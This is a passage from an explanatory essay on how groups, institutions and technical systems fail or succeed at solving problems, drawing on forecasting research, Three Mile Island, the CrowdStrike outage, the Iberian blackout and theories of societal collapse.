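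The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), describes how copying can preserve knowledge that no one understands. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains chemicals that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but people who eat roots prepared this way for years can develop chronic cyanide poisoning. A woman who skipped the later steps would save hours of work and notice no harm. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the whole procedure, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem there.

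Individuals learn badly from delayed feedback, as the experiments on dynamic systems showed, but traditions can sometimes adapt to it over generations. If families that prepare a food more safely are healthier, and others imitate them, the recipe gradually improves. *The Cultural Niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that this process explains how people came to live in the Arctic and in deserts, where no individual could work out alone how to survive. But the process needs many trials and survivors to copy, so it offers little protection against a catastrophe that happens once.

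The number of people who learn from each other also matters. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the Collective Brain*, argued that inventions come mostly from recombining existing ideas, lucky mistakes and small improvements. On their account, the rate of invention depends on how many minds a society connects, how accurately people copy each other and how much they differ.

Henrich had earlier put the effect of numbers into a formula. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he imagined that everyone in a population of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most do worse than their model, but a lucky few do better, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average skill then changes in each generation by

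−*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

*α* is how far a typical learner falls short of the model they copy, and *β* measures how much learners vary. Skill stays level when the two parts cancel, at a population of *N* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α*/*β* is 7, about 620 people can keep the skill. If a harder skill raises the ratio to 9, it takes about 4,550.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians no longer made bone tools or ate scaled fish. Henrich concluded that the population, which he put at about 4,000, had become too small to keep its more difficult skills.

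Vaesen, Collard, Cosgrove and Roebroeks disputed this in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They objected that people in small societies learn mainly from parents and other relatives, rather than from the most skilled person in the whole population. Tasmanians may also have given up fishing because seals and shellfish were a better use of their time. The popular claim that they had forgotten how to make fire is based on poor colonial records.

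*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared ten island societies and found that the larger ones had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex, Beugin, Godelle and Raymond, 2013) tested the effect of group size in a laboratory. In groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, 366 people were shown how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net in a computer game. They then made their own versions and could learn from what others in their group had made. The larger groups lost less of the original skill, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both techniques in use.

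But more contact isn't always better. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had groups of six search for a cure for an imaginary virus by combining ingredients. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work soon settled on one approach. Groups with fewer links explored several approaches and later combined them into better cures. If every laboratory reads the same journals and every ministry copies the same policy, knowledge is unlikely to be lost, but people may stop looking for alternatives too early.

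### How groups correct errors

Inherited knowledge helps little with a new question, but people can still check each other's answers, most simply by averaging them. The English scientist Francis Galton, in *Vox Populi* (1907), examined 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a competition at a country fair. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1 per cent of the true weight of 1,198.

For yes-or-no questions, the French mathematician Condorcet proved a similar result in 1785, now called the jury theorem. Suppose *n* people vote, where *n* is odd, and each is independently right with probability *p*. The chance that the majority is right is

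P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. Three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time have a 65 per cent chance of a correct majority. For 101 such voters the expected number of correct votes is about 61, with a standard deviation of about 5, so fewer than 51 correct votes would be unusual. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

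The theorem assumes that the voters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that four-fifths of the questions are straightforward, and each voter has a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right. On the remaining fifth, the evidence everyone has seen is misleading, and each voter has only a 20 per cent chance. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time on average.

| Number of voters | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared misleading evidence |
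|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

With shared evidence, the majority can't be right more than 80 per cent of the time, because it gets nearly every misleading question wrong. Voters are also likely to agree strongly on those questions, so a large majority is no sign that they haven't been misled. A committee of eleven would struggle to notice the problem from its record, since its accuracy is almost the same whether or not its members share evidence.

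The same thing happens with numerical estimates. If the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* judges is only as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, averaging a hundred judges is about as good as averaging four independent ones, and adding more judges cannot improve on four.

People can create this correlation just by watching each other. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see others' guesses before guessing again. Those students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate overall, and the students became more confident.

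Talking can still help, as it did with the Linda problem, even where a vote would fail. In one puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or E alone. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, found that only 9 per cent of people working alone solved it, so a vote would almost always have gone wrong, but 75 per cent of groups of five or six solved it by discussion. One person could point out that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, and the others could see that this was true. Science and courts rely on this kind of argument, but it is less useful for predicting a war or an election.

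### Experts and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years testing how well experts make such predictions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he collected some 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. On average the experts did little better than if they had given every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

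Tetlock found that specialists' forecasts in their own fields were hardly more accurate than those of well-informed outsiders. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field, while those who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds did better. Experts whom journalists consulted more often tended to be less accurate, perhaps because journalists prefer a confident story.

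Politics looked more predictable in later work than these results suggest. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which teams forecast events such as elections, armed clashes and changes in oil prices, usually less than a year ahead. The tournament used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

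Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), it beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that about an hour's training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. Working in teams also helped. The project put the best 2 per cent of its forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Their forecasts 300 days before an event were more accurate than ordinary forecasters' at 100 days.

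Part of the project's success came from how it combined forecasts. If five people each put an event at 70 per cent for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies a higher figure. The project's statisticians therefore moved the average further from 50 per cent. They moved it less for teams of superforecasters, whose members had already shared what they knew. Here too, another opinion was more valuable when it was more independent of the others.

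The tournaments show that institutions can make up for some individual errors when questions are clear, answers come soon and someone scores the forecasts. Few governments or companies work this way, but forecasting tournaments continue, and some now include AI systems. Even the best forecasters have a limited range. In Tetlock's earlier study, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, which is less time than it takes to plan and build many power stations.

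### Where institutions fail

In April 1961 President Kennedy approved a plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them in three days. Kennedy's advisers had assumed that the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains if the landing failed, but about eighty miles of swamp and jungle lay between them and the mountains. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of those advisers, had opposed the plan in private memoranda but said little in the meetings. The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), blamed the decision on a desire for agreement so strong that members of a close group stop examining the alternatives.

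Groupthink became a popular explanation for bad decisions, although the evidence for Janis's full theory is weak. He chose famous failures and then looked for symptoms of groupthink in them. Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, used documents released later to argue that Kennedy's political calculations mattered more than harmony among his advisers.

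A narrower finding has held up better. Since a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, researchers have often given every member of a group the same few facts in favour of one candidate, and divided the facts that make a stronger case for another among the members. Together they have enough information to choose the better candidate, but they spend most of the discussion on what everyone already knows. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full facts.

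Bad incentives can cause failures even when people have the information they need and could use it. In the United States before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them, and could take their business to a competitor if they disliked the rating. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011) found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Thousands of investors had relied on the same few agencies, so they made the same mistake at the same time. Better reasoning by the analysts might have changed little, because the agencies earned more from generous ratings.

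Investors found out within a few years whether they were right, but forecasts of the largest risks get no such test, and argument may not resolve disagreements about them either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the chance of various catastrophes. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger and colleagues, reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 and 0.38 per cent. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading others, yet the two groups' estimates barely converged.

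Some of their shorter-range forecasts can now be checked, and both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and this happened in July of that year. But the Institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so that accuracy cannot be used to decide whose extinction estimate to trust.

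## How errors spread through complex technical systems

Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, each of which goes right 99.9 per cent of the time, and one mistake is enough to spoil the result. If the mistakes are independent, the whole job succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). If someone checks every step and catches nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 10,000 goes wrong, and the job succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A second check, as good as the first and independent of it, raises this to 99 per cent. On these figures, people who often make mistakes could still run very complicated systems.

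But suppose half the mistakes come from an error in a manual that the workers and the checkers all use. No checker will notice those, so one check raises the success rate only to 58 per cent and a second to 60, and no number of further checks can get it above 61. Checks and backups often share a weakness in this way. Engineers who review each other's work have studied the same textbooks and read the same drawings, and two backup pumps may draw power from one cable. People may also check less carefully if they know somebody else will check after them.

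The arithmetic overstates the risk in one respect, because most mistakes in real systems do no harm. A large plant always has something out of order and keeps running on its backups and safety margins. Serious accidents usually happen when several faults combine.

### Three Mile Island

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems combinations of errors are bound to happen eventually, however hard people try to prevent them. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopaedia entry on his theory, he gives two conditions for this. The system must be interactively complex, meaning that its parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. It must also be tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in.

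A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another may be both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning that they follow from how the systems are built, even if they are rare.

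His main example was the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which partly melted on 28 March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, describes the sequence in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about 4 a.m. the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped as steam.

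A light in the control room showed that the valve was no longer receiving the signal to open, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The reactor vessel had no gauge for its water level, because in normal operation it was always full. The operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank, and that level was high. They knew that filling the pressuriser completely could damage the system, so when emergency pumps began adding water, they cut back the flow. Later the main coolant pumps started to shake, and the operators turned them off. The core, now partly out of the water, overheated.

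*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the campaign group TMIA, says that the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes and that more than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. According to Perrow, over half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who had just arrived had not worked out what was wrong. Little radiation escaped, and the NRC reports no detectable effects on health.

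Perrow counted four failures, any of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. Three of them had happened before. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built both reactors, then suggested warning every plant with the same equipment. His memo circulated within the company for months, partly because some experts feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressuriser, and the company sent out the warning only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

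The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), argued that ordinary bad management explains the accident better than Perrow's theory does. The unsent warning supports his view. Perrow replies that warnings stand out only afterwards. American plants sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and nobody could tell which ones would matter. Even with hindsight, the experts had not found a rule that was safe in every case. Perrow points out that the new instructions proved dangerous when another plant followed them a few months later, and were then changed to something closer to the old ones.

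Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He himself wrote that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez accidents did not fit it, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He attributed such accidents partly to the pressure to produce more and to companies' ability to shift the risk onto the public.

### What "human error" leaves out

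The President's Commission on Three Mile Island assigned blame widely but named the operators' actions as the major cause. The Essex Corporation, which studied the accident for the NRC, concluded that the operators erred because of poor equipment design, poorly presented information, and inadequate procedures and training. The two reports agree on what the operators did but differ in how far back they trace the cause.

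A useful test is whether other competent people in the same position would have done the same. The Davis-Besse operators already had, so replacing the staff at Three Mile Island would probably not have prevented the accident, but a gauge for the water level in the reactor might have.

Perrow calls many operator errors "retrospective" because nobody would have considered them errors if things had turned out well. Investigators seldom study cases in which an operator broke a rule and prevented an accident. They also tend to find faults wherever they look. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves in use, and staff testified that they expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times. Two were wrongly closed on the day of the accident. To learn how dangerous such a fault is, someone would have to inspect plants that had the same fault but no accident, and Perrow complains that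 nobody does.

The British psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of how such faults combine. In *Human Error* (1990), he distinguished active failures, such as slips by people at the controls, from latent ones, such as a bad design or a cut in maintenance, which may do no harm for years. He later compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. A single event, such as a flood, can also make every defence fail at once, and improving each defence separately would do little to prevent this.

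Reason's Swiss cheese model is easier to apply after an accident than before one, because it doesn't show where the holes are. Extra safeguards can contribute to accidents, although the model can give the impression that adding a slice always helps. The plant at Three Mile Island had added the misleading light as a safeguard after an earlier failure of the valve. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, the test of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl disaster.

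### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes American aircraft carriers, where young crews with a high turnover launch and land jets on a short, moving deck. When things get busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) retells the story of a seaman who lost a tool on deck and reported it. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

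The Berkeley group found similar habits in air traffic control, and concluded that training, redundancy and a willingness to report mistakes can make a complex system very safe. But air traffic control is less tightly coupled than it looks. Perrow notes that rules on the distance between aircraft loosened the coupling, and controllers can also make a plane circle until they are ready for it. Carrier crews practise landings constantly and learn at once how each one went, but nobody can get that kind of repeated practice with real meltdowns.

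The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons, including its false alarms. According to Perrow's summary of the results, training was ineffective and people often failed to learn from accidents, because groups within the military put their own interests ahead of safety. Sagan judged that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. A defender of the Berkeley view could reply that no American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

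Counting accidents cannot settle the dispute, because Perrow predicts they will be rare and the Berkeley group never claimed they would stop altogether. Researchers would have to rate many systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records, then compare well-run and badly run examples of each type. If the well-run systems had fewer simple breakdowns but about as many accidents from unexpected combinations of failures, Perrow would be right. Frederick Wolf (2001) made a start by comparing American refineries, and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases. That fits Perrow's theory, but a refinery with more equipment also has more places to leak.

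For now, the evidence supports a limited version of each view. Good organisation clearly prevents many accidents, but its best-documented successes come from systems where people can practise, pause and try again.

### When networks become unstable

Mathematicians and physicists have studied how failures spread without assuming that anyone makes a mistake. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), the ecologist Robert May imagined *S* species, each of which returns to its normal numbers at the same rate after a small disturbance if the others stay constant. Any species affects any other with probability *C*. The strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*, measured relative to the rate of recovery. If *S* is large, the whole system is almost certainly stable when

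*σ*√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is greater than 1. With 100 species and a one-in-ten chance of a link, *σ* must be below about 0.32. With 400 species it must be below about 0.16, so a system four times as large can tolerate effects only half as strong. Many ecologists had assumed that complexity made ecosystems more stable, and May showed that it doesn't do so automatically.

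May's result depends on the links being random, but the links in evolved and engineered systems are not. Allesina and Tang (2012) found that large systems are much more likely to be stable if linked parts have opposite effects on each other, as when a predator benefits from its prey and the prey suffers. A thermostat uses the same principle when it turns the heating down as a room gets warmer. May's condition also applies only to small disturbances, and an unstable system may settle into a different state without collapsing.

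Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled how failures spread between two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. In their model, each power station is paired with one communications node, and neither works without the other. When some stations fail, their partners fail too. These failures can cut off other stations or nodes from the main part of their network, and those then fail along with their partners.

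A single network with random links, averaging four per node, keeps a large connected part until about 75 per cent of its nodes have failed. Two such networks that depend on each other break up when only about 39 per cent of the nodes in one of them fail, and they do so suddenly, with little warning from smaller losses.

The model assumes that every node depends completely on its partner, no station has a backup and nobody repairs anything. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that the breakdown becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network. Korkali and colleagues (2017) used a more realistic model of how electricity flows and found that links between power and communications networks can even reduce the risk, because operators with better information can stop a cascade. These models show how sudden collapse could happen, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely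 it is in a real grid.

In *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013), the physicist and sociologist Dirk Helbing argued that global trade, finance, energy and communications now depend on each other so strongly that they can become unstable without any outside shock, even when the people in charge are skilled, well informed and doing their best. Similarly, a traffic jam can form on a crowded road even when nobody drives badly. Helbing recommended buffers, more variety and ways of disconnecting parts of a network in an emergency.

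If Helbing is right, cleverer operators would not be enough to prevent instability, because the problem is in the connections. That weakens the argument that human limits cause fragility, although people also designed the connections and may have failed to foresee their effects. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) do blame limited understanding, claiming that people's ability to model society lags behind its rapid changes. They mainly assert this, and neither they nor Helbing measured how close the world is to instability.

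### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike makes software that runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

In its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch that had been in its software since February. The definition of one kind of file listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the last input, so the program had never tried to read it. When the new file required a particular value, the program tried to read the missing input, and Windows crashed.

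None of the checks could have caught the fault. The software had passed automated tests, manual tests and a stress test, and several earlier releases had worked, but all of these accepted any value for the 21st input. A separate program had approved the new file, but it was written on the assumption that 21 inputs would be supplied.

CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes. Computers that had already crashed often couldn't start properly to receive the new one, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. By 29 July about 99 per cent of the affected software was running again.

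The mismatch was a technical fault, and it survived partly because of a cognitive limit: the people who designed the tests did not think of the one case that mattered. Neither explains the scale of the damage, which was so large because CrowdStrike sent the file to its customers without a staged release. If the file had gone first to one computer in a hundred, it would probably have crashed tens of thousands of machines instead of millions. The incentive to be quick probably mattered most, since CrowdStrike had designed these files for a fast response to new attacks. The company has since introduced staged releases.

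### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about a minute and a half. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, calls this Europe's most severe blackout in over twenty years and the first of its kind.

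One blackout was the first of its kind because excessive voltage caused it. Grids normally fail when lines overload or generation falls short. Long power lines raise the voltage when they carry little current, and other equipment has to lower it by absorbing reactive power.

In the half-hour before the Iberian blackout, power flows swung back and forth twice. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. But this spread the power more thinly over more lines, so the voltage rose. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) names this overlooked interaction as a direct cause. Participants in Dörner's Tanaland simulation similarly overlooked the side effects of their interventions.

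ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the timing of the collapse:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
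| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Each plant that shut down to protect itself had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants shut down. Automatic systems then cut off customers to make up for the lost generation, as designed. According to Bialek, this reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage even more.

By 10 p.m. Spain was meeting almost half of its electricity demand, according to a Spanish government inquiry reported by Balkan Green Energy News. Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m., and Spain's transmission system at about 4 a.m.

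The cascade was too fast for anyone to stop by hand, but Spain's shunt reactors, which lower voltage, had to be switched manually. Some plants also disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. These were technical faults, but the panel says solutions were already available. Incentives and rules better explain why Spain had not used them. Some conventional power stations did less to control voltage than the rules required and paid no penalty. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had for years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability. pv Europe reports that solar and wind industry groups said their members had not been legally allowed to help. Spain changed the rule in June 2025.

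Responsibility is still in dispute. In April 2026 the Spanish competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against the grid operator and several power companies. Unlike Spain, Portugal already required its renewable plants to help control voltage. Bialek says that Portugal had no voltage problem of its own and lost power only because it was connected to Spain. Portuguese engineers presumably had the same cognitive limits as Spanish ones, so the difference in rules probably mattered more than those limits.

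## Whether problems grow faster than the ability to solve them

Spain already had the means to prevent its blackout, so that problem was within its engineers' abilities, but later problems might not be. One version of the argument from cognitive limits says that people can cope today but will eventually fail, because the demands on them keep rising while their brains stay the same. Engelbart believed something like this in 1962, but he didn't measure the demands or people's ability to meet them.

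The claim compares two rates of growth. The capacity to solve problems depends on brains, but also on how many people are working and on their tools, knowledge and institutions. Suppose that capacity is now 50 per cent greater than people need and grows by 2 per cent a year. If demand grows by 3 per cent a year, it will overtake capacity in about 42 years, but if it grows by 1 per cent, the margin will keep widening. The fact that brains have stayed the same doesn't show which of these is happening.

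### Tainter and the cost of complexity

*The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), by the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter, gives the best-known reason to expect trouble. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, laws and armies, all of which take resources to maintain. They tend to use the most efficient solutions first, so each later addition brings less benefit for the resources it uses. Tainter's *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* (2011) argues that problems usually force societies to become more complex, and rejects the common view that complexity is a luxury people adopt when they have energy to spare. He therefore thinks that saving energy is not enough to make a society sustainable.

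A made-up formula shows how this could make a society fragile. Suppose its complexity costs *C* units a year and brings benefits worth 20√*C*.

| Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 75 |
| 361 | 380 | 19 |

The surplus shrinks even though the benefits keep growing. A society could survive a bad harvest that destroys 60 units in the first two rows, but the same loss would ruin it in the third. Tainter's explanation is that a society would go past the first row because new problems keep arriving, and ignoring an invasion is worse than paying for a bigger army. USV's *Joseph Tainter* (2022), a review on an investment firm's website, highlights two ways the society could then collapse. It may have too few reserves to survive a shock, or the people who carry most of the burden may resist.

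Tainter's main example is the western Roman Empire. Conquest paid for itself at first, and after seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BCE Rome could stop taxing its citizens' land in Italy. Once expansion slowed, the empire had to pay for its army and administration mainly from each year's harvests. Emperors who ran short of money put less silver in the coins. The denarius was almost pure silver under Augustus and less than 5 per cent silver by about 270 CE. Diocletian and Constantine restored order with more soldiers, more officials and higher taxes. According to Tainter, peasants then abandoned poorer land, and some people did little to resist invaders.

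Historians have pointed out that the eastern half of the empire had much the same taxes and bureaucracy, yet outlived the western half by nearly a thousand years. Tainter argues that the Byzantines saved themselves by drastically simplifying their state, but they did so in the seventh century, so this doesn't explain how they survived the fifth. Peter Heather, in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), cites archaeological evidence that much of the countryside was prosperous in the fourth century, when on Tainter's account it should have been close to exhaustion. Heather attributes the western empire's fall more to stronger enemies and to the Vandals' capture of North Africa, which cost the western government a large part of its revenue.

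Some archaeologists object to the idea of collapse. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, stresses that people often moved and reorganised when their states failed. The Maya abandoned many of their southern cities in the ninth century, but millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

Another difficulty is that nobody has a good measure of complexity or its benefits. Historians can usually find rising costs in states that fell, but also in many that didn't. And even if Tainter is right, his theory has little to do with cognitive limits, since a society of geniuses would also start with the solutions that take the fewest resources. *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1995) recommends that people learn where they stand in this process and develop more energy for solving problems, but doesn't suggest that they need better minds.

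### Homer-Dixon's ingenuity gap

In *The Ingenuity Gap*, the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon (1995) treats ideas as the scarce resource. He defines ingenuity as ideas applied to practical problems, whether technical, such as a new crop variety, or social, such as a better system of credit. The requirement for ingenuity is the minimum a society needs to stay as satisfied as before as resources grow scarcer. The supply is what the society thinks of and puts into practice. A gap opens if the requirement grows faster than the supply.

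Deforestation shows why the requirement might grow quickly. A country that runs short of iron ore has to find a substitute, but one that cuts down its forests loses timber and may also lose soil and regular rainfall. The eroded soil can clog irrigation systems and smother the coral reefs that the country's fisheries depend on. The country then has several interacting problems to solve at once.

Homer-Dixon names four things that can limit the supply of ingenuity. Markets may fail to price a resource, small groups may block reforms that would harm their interests, money or trained people may be scarce, and science itself has limits. He lists human cognitive limits as one of four constraints on science, and supports this with quotations rather than measurements. His account of reform is more detailed. Scarcity drives groups to defend what they have, which makes new institutions harder to build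 just when a society needs them. These groups may block a reform even when they know it would help.

He also concedes a good deal to optimists. He writes that every generation thinks the world is becoming too complex, and that most have managed well. A city receives thousands of tons of food and fuel a day, largely through routines that take much less ingenuity to follow than they took to create. He expected crises to be regional, with some poor countries falling behind while others coped.

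So far most have coped better than that suggests. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that the share of people in developing countries who were undernourished fell from about 23 per cent in the early 1990s to about 13 per cent in the mid-2010s, although progress was slower in sub-Saharan Africa. This doesn't refute the theory, because Homer-Dixon admitted that he had no precise measure of ingenuity and could not say how large a gap would be. In a book also called *The Ingenuity Gap*, Homer-Dixon (2000) extended the idea from scarce resources to the complexity and pace of modern life, where the need for ingenuity and its supply are even harder to measure.

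### How many researchers it takes

Economists have measured part of the supply. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the result ÷ effective number of researchers

The result might be the density of transistors on a chip, the yield of a crop or the output of a whole economy. The effective number of researchers is spending on research divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so expensive equipment counts as research effort too.

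For decades chip makers roughly doubled the density of transistors every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, research productivity fell by the same factor. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed somewhat, so productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41. At that rate of decline, roughly 5 per cent a year, the country has to double its research effort about every thirteen years to keep growing at the same rate.

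The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, questions that benchmark. Research has become far more productive if progress is measured by the number of transistors added. Forty years of doubling every two years make a chip about a million times denser, so if 18 times as many researchers now achieve the next doubling, each of them adds over 50,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did at the start.

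Which measure is better depends on the problem. Eradicating smallpox took a fixed amount of knowledge, and once people had it the problem was over. But if a danger grows by a constant percentage each year, like an epidemic in its early stages, defences that improve by a constant amount each year will eventually fall behind. The economists' figures would therefore support the claim about rising demands only for problems that keep growing in proportion to their size, and the paper doesn't measure how fast problems grow. It also covers little of what Homer-Dixon calls social ingenuity, such as a better way to run a bank regulator, which might never be recorded as research.

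### The burden of knowledge

Ideas could become harder to find because, as Tainter argues, people find the easy ones first. In an article from Utah State University, he warned that the system of innovation was on its way to becoming "either unproductive or unaffordable". Another explanation, which depends more directly on human minds, is that every new researcher starts out ignorant and can only learn so fast, even though a discovery can outlive its discoverer and be copied with almost no effort.

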